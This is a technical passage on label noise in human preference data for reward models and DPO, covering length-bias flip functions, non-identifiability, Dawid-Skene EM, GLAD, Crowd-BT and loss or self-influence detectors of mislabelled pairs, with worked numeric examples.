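The network trained on boundary noise scored better than the one trained on uniform noise by the only measure available without clean labels, but its clean accuracy was lower. Using the full training set instead of a tenth of it raised clean accuracy from 82% to 89% under uniform noise, while accuracy under boundary noise stayed at about 76%.

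### Length bias as a flip function

A lean towards long answers needs the most general model, with different rates for the two labels. Take the egg question again, where the short response A truly leads by two points. Suppose that annotators unconsciously add one point to B for every 100 words by which it is longer, and write d for the extra length in hundreds of words. They then choose A with probability σ(2 − d) instead of σ(2). If labels for B never flip, the formula for q gives

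f_A(d) = 1 − σ(2 − d) / σ(2), and f_B(d) = 0

| Extra words in B | True labels for A that flip | Recorded labels that favour B | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12% | 1 |
| 100 | 17% | 27% | 0.61 |
| 200 | 43% | 50% | 0 |
| 300 | 69% | 73% | 0 |

The two flip rates sum to less than 1 in every row, so Menon and colleagues' condition holds, but the majority is still wrong in the last row. A's true lead is two points in all four rows and only the length changes, so the errors are not concentrated near the boundary.

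The last column uses a measure from Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*. For two classes it is (q − ½)/(η − ½), with negative values set to zero, so it is zero when the recorded labels no longer favour the right answer. *Label Noise* proves a limit on how well any training method can do in the worst case. If 10% of pairs have no signal, there is some such problem on which the method's error rate is at least five percentage points above that of the best possible classifier, however many noisy labels it gets, because it can only guess on those pairs. The paper also shows that ordinary training, with no allowance for noise, comes close to this limit. Without some further assumption, changing the loss function can't correct for pairs where most of the labels are wrong.

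Xu and colleagues model the flip rate as a logistic function of several features, including the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between their lengths. This function can describe annotators who get tired of long texts, but it leaves out any preference for longer responses. The absolute difference doesn't show which response is longer, so a label for the longer response is as likely to flip as a label for the shorter one.

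The method works well within that limit. Xu and colleagues simulated a flip function and reversed every label whose computed flip rate was above 0.8. They trained small language models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset reversed, standard DPO picked the better response 52% of the time and their version 71%. But the simulated errors came from the same family of functions as the correction, so the result is little evidence of how the method handles errors that consistently favour one side.

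### The usual way to simulate such errors

Many experiments on instance-dependent errors take their errors from a recipe in Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Part-dependent Label Noise*. *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) follows it, and so do Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, who reproduce it step by step. For an average error rate τ, it goes like this:

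1. For each example, draw a flip rate from a bell curve centred on τ, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and limits at 0 and 1.
2. Fill a matrix with random numbers. (Xia and colleagues use a separate matrix for each true class, and the later papers use one for all.)
3. Multiply the example's features, such as the pixels of a picture, by the matrix. This gives one score for each possible label.
4. Discard the score of the true label and convert the others into probabilities that add up to the flip rate from step 1.
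5. Draw the recorded label, keeping the true one with the remaining probability.

The recipe uses an example's content only at step 3, where it affects which wrong label the example might get. Step 1 sets the chance of getting a wrong label at all, and it ignores the content. A preference pair has only one wrong label, so step 4 assigns it the whole flip rate whatever the features are, and the recipe produces uniform flips. With more than two labels, two examples with identical features divide their errors among the wrong labels in the same way, but each still draws its own flip rate. Zhu, Song and Liu nevertheless describe the noise as strongly instance-dependent, on the grounds that identical features get identical probabilities.

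Even with ten classes, the errors look unlike human ones. People confuse things that resemble each other, and they favour features that are meaningful to them, such as length or confidence. A random projection mixes all the features with arbitrary weights, so it may be as likely to change a cat's label to "truck" as to "dog", although Xia and colleagues motivate their method with psychological evidence that people recognise objects by their parts.

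*Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020) ties errors to difficulty instead. It trains a network on the clean labels, records the network's predictions throughout training, and flips the labels of the examples that the network was most likely to mislabel. Each new label is the class that the network confused with the right one. This method would work with two classes, but examples that are hard for a network may not be hard for an annotator, and it still wouldn't produce a bias towards longer responses. An experimenter has to build that bias into the flip rate, as in the table above or in a simulated teacher.

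### Why single labels can't reveal the errors

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs that cannot be distinguished from one another by their content. Each pair has one label, and 300 of the labels favour A. At least three explanations would fit this split.

| Explanation | True labels for A | Wrong among the 300 labels for A | Wrong among the 700 labels for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 300 | 0 | 0 |
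| 75% of all labels flip | 900 | 75 | 675 |
| Two thirds of the labels for A flip, and none for B | 900 | 0 | 600 |

In the second row, q = 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.30. Menon and colleagues' condition excludes this explanation because the two flip rates sum to 1.5. It allows the explanation in the third row, where they sum to 0.67 and q = 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.30. The number of wrong labels could be 0 or 600, and another million labels collected the same way would only confirm the 30%. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable, meaning that different explanations predict the same data.

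Any attribution score that uses only the pairs and their recorded labels has the same inputs under all three explanations, so it gives the same outputs. It may rank the labels for B as suspicious or as normal, but it can't be right in every row.

Training simply adopts the recorded labels. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, work out what DPO converges to in the ideal case, where the model can fit each pair separately. Let u be the lead that the model gives A over B. In DPO this is an implicit reward, calculated from how much training has raised the probability of each response. The expected loss on a pair is

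−q log σ(u) − (1 − q) log σ(−u)

The slope of the loss with respect to u is σ(u) − q, which is zero when u equals log(q / (1 − q)), the log-odds of the recorded label. If q = 0.3 and η = 0.9, the model puts A 0.85 points behind B when it should put A 2.20 points ahead. Reward models have the same loss and therefore the same optimum, as Wang and colleagues also show for a constant flip rate.

Uniform flips have a milder effect. If 20% of all labels flip, η = 0.9 becomes q = 0.74, and A's lead shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05 but stays positive. In the length example, by contrast, the log-odds are exactly 2 − d, so the reward includes the annotators' bonus for length. A fully trained model would score the wrong egg answer one point above the right one if the wrong answer were 300 words longer.

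The losses are then misleading as well. Under the third explanation in the table, each of the 600 wrong labels for B has a loss of 0.36, while each correct label for A has a loss of 1.20.

### Assumptions that narrow down the explanations

Choosing between explanations requires either an assumption or information beyond the noisy labels. Im and Grigas prove that, in the worst case, training on these labels alone leaves an error proportional to the average noise rate, however much data there is.

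Researchers commonly assume a form for the flip rates. Wang and colleagues can undo the distortion exactly if the rate is constant and below one half. However, they mention social bias and lack of expertise as causes of noise, which makes a constant rate hard to believe. They can't observe the rate, so they tune it. Xu and colleagues assume the rate is a logistic function of known features, but their guarantee for learning that function requires an already accurate preference model. In practice, they rely on a warm-up early in the language model's training to supply one. When they skipped the warm-up in a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy fell from at least 97% to between 77% and 85%.

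Smoothness is another candidate: similar pairs should have the same true label. Zhu, Song and Liu assume this for each example and its two nearest neighbours. If p is the share of such groups whose true label is A, and flips are independent with constant rates, then the chances of seeing one, two or three recorded labels for A are

P(A) = p(1 − f_A) + (1 − p)f_B

P(A, A) = p(1 − f_A)² + (1 − p)f_B²

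P(A, A, A) = p(1 − f_A)³ + (1 − p)f_B³

That gives three equations in three unknowns, and the left-hand sides can be counted in the data. The equations still have two solutions, because swapping the two true labels and adjusting the flip rates to match also satisfies them. Zhu, Song and Liu choose between the solutions by assuming that a true label is more likely to be recorded correctly than flipped. Length bias can break this assumption. Where 73% of annotators prefer the long wrong answer, the method would classify that answer as better and the other 27% of labels as errors.

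Examples whose true label is certain, known as anchor points, provide outside information. If A is certainly better, η is 1 and q is 1 − f_A, so the share of recorded labels for B is the flip rate. A kitchen timer could provide anchors for questions about eggs. But each anchor gives the flip rate only for pairs like itself, so extending it to other pairs requires a rule. Xia and colleagues treat an example as a weighted combination of parts and combine the parts' flip rates using the same weights. When they have no anchors, they estimate them from the noisy data, so the original problem returns.

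A broader set of trusted pairs is better still. Qu and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, one can learn weights for the noisy labels by checking the resulting model against trusted labels, and that training with these weights reaches the same optimum as training on clean data. For η = 0.9 and q = 0.3, each label for A must count 21 times as much as a label for B. The proof assumes that every kind of pair has some chance of entering the trusted set. If the set contained no long, wrong answers, the method could not learn the right weights for them.

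To avoid the expense of trusted labels, Qu and colleagues' practical method rewards the model for making the same choice after the prompt is translated from English to Chinese and back. They tested it on randomly flipped labels. It would probably do little against length bias, since a model that always picks the longer response would still make the same choice after translation.

The remaining option is to collect more labels for the same pair. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, show that identifiability with C classes requires at least 2C − 1 labels per example, which is three for a preference pair. To save money, they take the extra labels from similar examples, but those labels will share any bias that depends on content. Labels from several people are more informative, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

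## Errors that depend on the annotator

When several people label the same item, their disagreements are evidence about who tends to be wrong, even if nobody knows the right answers. Medical statisticians studied this problem before machine learning researchers did, because doctors can record different answers for the same patient. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true response is unknown. Many later models of crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of online workers supply the labels, build on this method.

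### One round of expectation-maximisation

Dawid and Skene give each annotator a confusion matrix, which lists the probability of each recorded label for each true label. For preference pairs, where A is the response shown first and B is the other, two numbers determine the matrix: how often the annotator picks A when A is better, and how often they pick B when B is better. The model assumes that an annotator has the same two numbers on every pair and that, given the true label, annotators err independently of each other.

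Expectation-maximisation (EM) estimates the true labels and the matrices together. It starts from a guess and alternates between two calculations. One estimates the matrices by counting errors against the current estimate of the true labels, and the other uses the matrices to work out which true labels are probable. Suppose that Kim, Lee and Max label five pairs.

| Pair | Kim | Lee | Max | Starting guess: share of votes for A | Probability of A after one round |
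|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | A | A | A | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | B | B | A | 33% | 17% |
| 4 | B | B | A | 33% | 17% |
| 5 | B | A | A | 67% | 76% |

The starting guesses add up to 3.33 pairs on which A is better and 1.67 on which B is better, so the probability that A is better before we look at a pair's labels is ⅔.

The maximisation step counts each pair partly as an A and partly as a B. Kim picked A on pairs 1 and 2, which make up 2 of the 3.33 A's, so the estimate is that Kim picks A 60% of the time when A is better. Kim picked B on the other three pairs, which contain all the B's, so the estimate is that Kim picks B 100% of the time when B is better. Lee's estimates are both 80%. Max always picked A, so his estimates are 100% when A is better and 0% when B is better.

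The expectation step then updates the probabilities of the true labels:

P(A is better | labels) ∝ P(A is better) × the product, over annotators, of P(their label | A is better)

For pair 3, this gives ⅔ × 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.053 for A and ⅓ × 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.267 for B. Dividing by the total puts A at 17%, down from 33%. Max's label multiplies both products by 1, so it no longer affects the result.

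The new probabilities become the guess for the next round, and this repeats until they settle. Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure", but it is only sure to find an explanation that fits well, and several may fit equally well. Further rounds take pair 5 to about 83% for A, which favours Lee over Kim. Kim and Lee agree on the other four pairs, and nothing in their labels makes either more credible. A is ahead only because the starting guess included Max's vote, and without Max, pair 5 would start at 50% and stay there.

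Collecting more pairs from the same three annotators wouldn't help, because only two of the three labels on each pair are informative, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the minimum is three.

The matrix describes Max's position bias exactly, but it can't describe a length bias. Suppose that Noa always picks the longer response, and that the longer response is better in 60% of pairs. If the developer shuffles the responses, Noa's matrix shows 60% accuracy for both labels, just like the matrix of someone who makes random mistakes on 40% of pairs. All of Noa's mistakes are on pairs where the shorter response is better, but the matrix doesn't record that. An analyst could redefine the two labels as "longer is better" and "shorter is better", and Noa's accuracy would then be 100% for the first and 0% for the second. But this only works for a bias that the analyst already suspects.

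### Difficult items and personal criteria

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, let accuracy depend on the item too. Their model, GLAD, gives annotator i an ability αᵢ and item j an easiness βⱼ, which is always positive:

P(annotator i labels item j correctly) = σ(αᵢβⱼ)

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time if the easiness is 0.25. An ability of zero means the annotator is guessing, and a negative ability means the annotator tends to give the wrong answer, perhaps after misreading the instructions.

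In a simulation with 50 annotators and 1,000 images, half of them hard, GLAD inferred the wrong label for 4.5% of the images. Dawid and Skene's method got 8.4% wrong and majority voting 11.2%. (The paper puts the ratio of good to bad annotators at 25 to 1, but the majority would then almost never be wrong. The results make sense if the ratio was the other way round.)

The researchers also asked online workers whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting. Answering "no" for every photograph would have matched the experts on 64%.

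In GLAD, difficulty can lower a competent annotator's accuracy towards 50%, but never below it. The model therefore suits near-ties better than the egg pair, where a flattering response can lead most people to the wrong answer. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds two more properties of the item: how well it separates good annotators from bad ones, and how easy it is to guess.

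Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, give annotators their own decision rules. Each item i has a list of features xᵢ, and each annotator j has a weight for every feature, wⱼ, and a threshold, τⱼ:

P(annotator j says yes to item i) = Φ(wⱼ · xᵢ − τⱼ)

Here Φ is an S-shaped curve much like σ. With preference pairs, one feature might be how much more accurate A is than B, and another how much longer A is. A careful annotator would give a large weight to accuracy, and Noa to length. The algorithm estimates the features, weights and thresholds from the labels, so nobody has to name the features beforehand.

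Welinder and colleagues tested this with pictures of imaginary creatures that differed in height and colour. They told some annotators to sort the creatures by height and others by colour, and the model recovered the two groups. They then asked online workers whether each of 240 photographs contained a duck, with 40 workers judging each photograph. A hundred of the photographs did, and most of the rest showed geese or grebes. The workers fell into roughly three groups. One picked out only the ducks, another also counted grebes as ducks, and a third counted both grebes and geese as ducks.

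The model labeled 75.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for majority voting and 60.4% for GLAD. GLAD barely beat the 58% for always answering "no", and it can't represent differences in people's ideas of what a duck is. Even the best model mislabeled a quarter of the photographs despite having 40 labels for each, because many workers made the same mistakes. A bird guide can settle which group is right here, but the model's output alone isn't enough to distinguish a bias from a difference in taste.

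### Annotators who reverse their comparisons

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the Bradley-Terry model to annotators of varying quality. In their version, Crowd-BT, annotator k reports the Bradley-Terry preference with probability ηₖ and its reverse otherwise:

P(k picks A) = ηₖ σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − ηₖ) σ(s_B − s_A)

The scores s play the same role as the reward r, and ηₖ describes the annotator, unlike η(x) in the earlier models of label noise. If the correct egg answer leads by two points, an annotator with ηₖ = 1 picks it 88% of the time, and one with ηₖ = 0.8 picks it 73% of the time. At ηₖ = 0.5, the labels are coin tosses, and fitting the model effectively discards them. Below 0.5, the labels are informative again if they are reversed.

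Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators comparing 100 objects. They drew 400 pairs and gave each pair ten labels. The table shows the share of all possible pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Average ηₖ | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, first assuming everyone is perfect | Crowd-BT, first testing each annotator on five trusted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 89.0% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
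| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

In the last two rows, most annotators are usually wrong, and without trusted pairs both methods rank the objects almost backwards. This happens because reversing the order of all the scores and replacing every ηₖ with 1 − ηₖ leaves each probability in the formula unchanged. The labels therefore fit one ranking with annotators who are usually right exactly as well as the opposite ranking with annotators who are usually wrong. Five trusted pairs per annotator were enough to choose between the two.

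The gain was smaller with real workers. When 624 people compared the reading difficulty of documents, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, though the workers were already good at this task.

Crowd-BT gives each annotator a constant flip rate, so it can identify someone who is careless or has the instructions backwards, but not someone who errs only on long responses. It also requires the same object to appear in several comparisons. In the simulation, each object appeared in eight pairs on average, but in much preference data a response appears in only one. For such data, a reward model would have to compute the scores from the text.

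### When annotators make the same mistakes

Suppose that three annotators each err 30% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%) or if all three do (0.3³ = 2.7%), a total of 21.6%. Now suppose that on some pairs the wrong answer is long and flattering, so each annotator errs 70% of the time. The majority is then wrong on 78.4% of these pairs. Using nine annotators instead of three would lower the majority's error rate to about 10% on the ordinary pairs but raise it to about 90% on the misleading ones.

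Agreement rates can't identify the misleading pairs, because two annotators agree 58% of the time on either kind of pair (0.7² + 0.3²). If the order of the responses is random, each pattern of votes is as common on misleading pairs as on the others. Dawid and Skene's method would therefore estimate a 30% error rate for every annotator on every pair. If all three annotators chose the same response, the method would estimate a 93% probability that they were right, but on the misleading pairs a unanimous choice is right only 7% of the time.

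A stronger shared bias would be even harder to detect. If each annotator erred 90% of the time on the misleading pairs, any two of them would agree on 82% of those pairs, and GLAD would infer from the high agreement that the pairs were easy.

Even if annotators decide independently on each pair, they violate the model's assumption when the same pairs make all of them more likely to err. Methods that compare annotators are therefore good at finding annotator-specific errors, but when the other annotators share an error, the careful annotator looks like the outlier.

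### A flip rate for each annotator and pair

*Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (Dawson and Polikar, 2021) lets errors depend on both the annotator and the item. In its labeler-dependent model, each annotator j is a separate classifier that chooses A on pair x with probability fⱼ(x). Annotator j's flip rate is therefore 1 − fⱼ(x) when A is truly better and fⱼ(x) when B is. These flip functions can describe Noa's length bias, Max's position bias, or an annotator who is weak on cooking and strong on law.

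The method needs only one label per item, as long as the dataset records who gave it. It trains a separate model on each annotator's labels to predict how that person would have labelled the remaining items. Every item then has a real or predicted label for every annotator, and an ordinary crowdsourcing method can combine these labels. The last step is to train a noise-tolerant classifier on the result.

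Dawson and Polikar tested it on handwritten digits with small neural networks as annotators. Nine networks gave their best guesses, supplying 1,000 labels each, about 8% of them wrong. A tenth network was set to give its second-best guess each time and supplied up to 49,000 wrong labels. As the bad labels came to outnumber the good ones, accuracy collapsed for three leading methods that ignored which annotator gave each label, but the new method's accuracy held up. The new method combines one label per annotator for each image, so the tenth network gained no extra influence by supplying more labels.

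When most annotators were saboteurs, every method failed. A bias that most people share has a similar effect on the pairs where it applies, even though everyone is labelling in good faith.

In *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu work out when several annotators can reveal errors that depend on content. They assume that each annotator has a fixed confusion matrix for most items, and that a minority of items, the outliers, cause unusual errors. Labels from a single annotator can't reveal the outliers, as in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs with one label each.

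With several annotators, each pair can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the annotators' probabilities of choosing A. For three annotators who are each wrong 30% of the time on ordinary pairs, a pair where A is clearly better lies at (0.7, 0.7, 0.7), one where B is clearly better lies at (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), and closer pairs lie on the straight line between them. If A is clearly better but the third annotator is swayed by the flattery in B, the pair stands out because it lies off the line, at (0.7, 0.7, 0.3).

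If all three are misled by it, the point moves to (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), which is back on the line, where an ordinary pair with B as the better response would be. The paper's proof rules out this case by assuming that outliers lie off the line (or, with more labels, off the corresponding plane or higher-dimensional space). The paper argues that more annotators make this assumption more plausible, which is reasonable for errors particular to one annotator, but extra annotators with the same bias would leave the point on the line.

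In practice nobody observes these probabilities, so the method has to estimate them from labels on many items. It did well on three image datasets with human labels. On one, where 100 workers had an average error rate of 43%, the resulting classifier was right 93.7% of the time, against 81.1% for the next best method. The items with the highest outlier scores included blurred and cluttered images. These experiments measured the classifier's accuracy but not how many of the flagged labels were wrong.

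### When each pair has one label

Dawid and Skene's method breaks down if every item has one label. The majority vote is then the label itself, so EM starts by assuming that everyone is right and concludes that everyone is perfect. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, replace the missing annotators with a classifier:

1. Train the classifier on the labels as they are.
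2. Treat its predictions on the training examples as the truth, and estimate each annotator's confusion matrix from how often they disagree with it.
3. Use the matrices to calculate how probable each true label is, retrain with these probabilities as weights, and repeat if necessary.

One test of this used 50,000 small pictures, each labeled once by one of 100 simulated workers. Some workers were always right and the others guessed. After two rounds, the classifier was almost as accurate as one trained with the workers' real confusion matrices. Each worker gave about 500 labels, which makes the guessers easy to spot.

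Khetan and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed budget and equally good workers, it is best to label as many examples as possible once each if the workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. This advice is for training a classifier, and a developer who follows it will have no second label to compare with the first when looking for errors. The proof assumes that error rates don't depend on the content of the example.

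When most annotators share a bias, a classifier trained on their labels can make the biased annotators look more accurate than the careful ones. Suppose that 20% of pairs contain a flattering wrong answer, which nine in ten annotators always choose and the tenth never does. On all other pairs, every annotator is right 90% of the time. The classifier learns the majority's choice on every pair, including the flattering answers. The biased annotators therefore agree with it on 92% of pairs but are right on only 72%, while the careful annotator agrees with it on 72% and is right on 92%.

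Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, estimate the quality of preference labels without looking at their content at all. They consider chatbot users who occasionally see two responses to their own prompt and click on one. Since nobody else labels the same prompt, Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with different models, one stronger than the other. If people in general prefer the stronger model's response with probability μ, a user with attentiveness a, between 0 and 1, picks it with probability

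½ + a(μ − ½)

A user who clicks at random picks each model half the time, so a record close to 50% suggests inattention. But a record of 60% could come from an attentive user with μ = 0.6 or a mostly inattentive one (a = 0.2) with μ = 1. To tell these apart, Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for all users, and they suggest having experts label a few tens of samples to estimate it.

Fifty samples may be too few. With a true μ of 0.6, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, while the gap to be measured is only 10. Each user would also need about 100 labels before a record of 60% is two standard errors above chance. Even then, a user who sincerely prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive.

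### What public preference datasets record

These methods need several labels for each pair and a code that shows which labels came from the same person. Few public datasets have both. MultiPref does, and two of the four annotators on each pair have relevant expertise, so it is a natural dataset for trying Dawid and Skene's model or one of its successors on preferences.

PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, uses annotator codes to link about 8,000 conversations with language models to the 1,500 people who had them and to their survey answers about their backgrounds and views. Each person wrote their own prompts and rated the responses, so no two people judged the same responses. The project also asked for conversations about values and controversial subjects, where a disagreement is less likely to be a mistake. With only about five conversations per person, PRISM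 is better suited to comparing groups than to estimating one person's error rate.

Other datasets are harder to use. An early release of 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes has a code for each voter, but about 13,000 people voted, so most of them cast far too few votes. OpenAI's summary comparisons identify the worker, which makes Khetan and colleagues' approach possible. HH-RLHF has only the chosen and rejected responses, without annotator IDs.

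Dawson and Polikar urge people who collect labels to record who gave each one. With that record, a developer can also add up influence scores by annotator and ask the same person again about a suspicious label.

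## Scores that use no trusted labels

A developer with one label per pair, no annotator codes and no trusted pairs can still train a reward model on the labels and see which ones it fits badly. The simplest way is to rank the labels by their training loss. Other scores use the margin (how much higher the model scores the chosen response than the rejected one), track an example through training, or estimate how training on an example affects the model's loss on it. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) fits more than two dozen methods into one framework. All of them train a model and measure each example, and many combine measurements from several checkpoints or models into one score. They also rely on the assumption that a wrong label breaks the patterns in the rest of the data, so a model should have more trouble learning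 it.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Learning Difficulty of Data*, describe measures based on loss, margin, gradients and cross-validation as highly correlated. With only two possible labels, some of these measures give the same ranking. If p is the probability that a reward model gives to the recorded label, the loss is −log p, the margin is log(p / (1 − p)), and the slope of the loss has size 1 − p, so the label with the highest loss also has the lowest margin and the steepest slope.

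Scores based on training dynamics use similar measurements taken throughout training. One adds up the margins, and another counts how often the model switches from not predicting the recorded label to predicting it.

### An example's influence on itself

For self-influence, both gradients in the influence formula belong to the same example, so the score is −gᵀH⁻¹g, where g is that example's gradient and H is the curvature. The score is negative because extra weight on an example lowers the model's loss on it. Researchers usually drop the minus sign and treat the examples with the largest values as suspicious. TracIn's version leaves out H and sums the squared length of g, multiplied by the learning rate, over several checkpoints.

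A large value means the model would fit the label much better if the label had more weight, which happens when few other examples support it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such an example "one of its kind".

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, tested self-influence on fairly realistic errors by changing 10% of the labels to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. Some newer methods have had easier tests. *f-INE* (2025) changes a random 20% of the labels on handwritten digits, and *Integrated Influence* (2025) flips a random 10% in samples of 1,000 pictures. *Integrated Influence* also explains that self-influence works there because randomly chosen wrong labels differ from each other as well as from the correct ones, so they don't support each other. Systematic errors do, and a small calculation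 shows how much this matters.

### When most of the similar labels are wrong

Suppose that a reward model treats a group of pairs as exactly alike. Response A is truly better in all of them, and annotators labelled a share ρ of them wrongly, so ρ is the local error rate. The model can give these pairs only one lead, u, for A over B. As in Qu and colleagues' calculation, training makes the model's probability for A equal to the share of recorded labels for A:

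σ(u) = 1 − ρ

A correct label then has a loss of −log(1 − ρ), and the slope of its loss with respect to u is −ρ. A wrong label has a loss of −log ρ and a slope of 1 − ρ. The curvature is ρ(1 − ρ) for both. Self-influence is the squared slope divided by the curvature:

wrong label: (1 − ρ)² / (ρ(1 − ρ)) = (1 − ρ)/ρ

correct label: ρ² / (ρ(1 − ρ)) = ρ/(1 − ρ)

| Local error rate ρ | Loss of a wrong label | Loss of a correct label | Self-influence of a wrong label | Self-influence of a correct label |
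|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.11 | 9.00 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 2.33 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 4.00 |

At an error rate of 10%, either score separates the wrong labels from the right ones. At 50% neither score separates them, and above 50% both rank the right labels as more suspect. If 80% of annotators pick the long, flattering answer about the egg, a detector will flag the labels from the 20% who picked the right one. Within the group, its AUC falls from 1 to 0 as ρ passes one half. Reversing the ranking would fix this, but it requires already knowing which groups to reverse.

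When a dataset contains both kinds of group, a spot check can make the detector look better than it is. For example, suppose a dataset has 900 ordinary pairs with 10% wrong labels and 100 misleading pairs with 90% wrong labels, so that each group has 90 errors. The 100 labels with the highest loss are the 90 errors in the ordinary group and the 10 correct labels in the misleading one. A perfect reviewer who checked those 100 would find that the detector was right 90% of the time. The other 90 errors would be among the labels with the lowest loss.

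Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, prove a version of this for any number of classes, assuming that flip rates depend only on the true class. Among examples with the same recorded label, the correctly labeled ones have lower loss if examples of each class receive their correct label at a higher rate than any other label, and at a higher rate than examples of any other class receive that label. When they broke this condition on CIFAR-10 by giving 50% or 60% of the pictures in each class the next class's label, wrong labels could have lower losses than correct ones.

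The condition can hold even when most labels are wrong, because the true label can still be the most common one if the mistakes are spread over many classes, as *LiLAW* (2025) points out. In another of their tests, Gui and colleagues replaced 70% of the CIFAR-10 labels with random draws from the ten classes, which makes about 63% of them wrong. Of the labels that their loss-based method kept, 88% were correct. A preference pair has only one possible wrong label, so mistakes can't be spread out in this way, and success on heavily corrupted image data is weak evidence that a method will work on preference data with the same error rate.

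### Which annotators get outvoted

The local error rate depends on who labelled the pairs. If annotator k supplied a share wₖ of the labels in a group and gets a share eₖ of them wrong, then

ρ = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … 

Noa, the annotator who always picks the longer response, is wrong on every pair where the shorter one is better. Suppose Noa and nine other annotators label equal shares of these pairs, and the other nine are wrong 10% of the time. The error rate on these pairs is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. Wrong labels have a loss of 1.66 and correct ones 0.21, so Noa's labels are easy to find.

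If Noa supplies half of the labels, ρ rises to 55% and the detector starts to flag the careful annotators. One prolific annotator similarly caused several methods to fail in Dawson and Polikar's experiment. A developer can prevent this by limiting how many labels of each kind one person supplies.

Such a limit doesn't help when annotators share an error. If all ten annotators are wrong on 70% of these pairs, ρ is 70% no matter how the developer divides the work. These scores amount to a vote among similar labels, so they have the same weakness as the methods that compare annotators.

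### How real networks differ

A real reward model has no separate parameter for each kind of pair, so what it learns from one kind changes its scores on others. A model that learned about cooking from well-labelled recipes may favour the right egg answer even if 60% of the labels on egg questions are wrong. But if longer answers are better on most other subjects, the model may favour length on egg questions too and pick a longer, wrong answer, even though most annotators chose the right one.

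Gui and colleagues also prove that the order of the losses stays the same if the model's probabilities are close enough to the ideal ones. For the group of identical pairs, the model's probability for A can be off by up to ½ − ρ, where ρ is the share of wrong labels. That allows an error of up to 0.4 when 10% of the labels are wrong, but only 0.1 when 40% are wrong.

Large networks can also memorise wrong labels, which shrinks the gradients of those examples. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) notes that gradient-based self-influence measures only gradient size, and that wrong labels can have smaller gradients than correct ones. In its test on part of CIFAR-10, finding 80% of the wrong labels with influence functions would have required checking 75% of the training images. The paper's own method, which compares two versions of the model to see how much training on an example lowers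 that example's loss, found over 80% within the first 300 images. That method still relies on errors being random, because it assumes that a wrong label has hardly any similar examples to support it.

Kim, Yun and Song (2023), in *Neural Relation Graph*, measured how well their detector found label errors at different points in training. They fine-tuned a large image model for 50 epochs (passes through the data) on about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, 8% of them mislabelled. The detector's average precision fell after about epoch 30. The top of the ranking kept improving, but errors further down became harder to find, and the researchers suspect memorisation was the cause. Averaging scores from four checkpoints raised average precision from 0.42 to 0.47 for loss and from 0.48 to 0.54 for margin.

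Earlier checkpoints help because networks usually learn common patterns before exceptions. Zhu, Wu and colleagues quote an earlier description of easy examples as those that simple patterns explain and that a network learns reliably in the first epoch. But "the longer response wins" is also a very simple pattern. If annotators share that bias, a reward model will probably learn it early, and the wrong labels that follow it will look easy from the start. Using more checkpoints would then make the detector more confident that those labels are correct.

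Choosing when to stop training, or how many labels to remove, is also difficult without trusted labels. George and colleagues tried to choose the cut-off using validation data with the same kinds of errors as the training data. The model scored better on this validation data when it reproduced the errors, so the procedure usually removed nothing and gave no improvement over training on all the data.

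### Correct labels that look wrong

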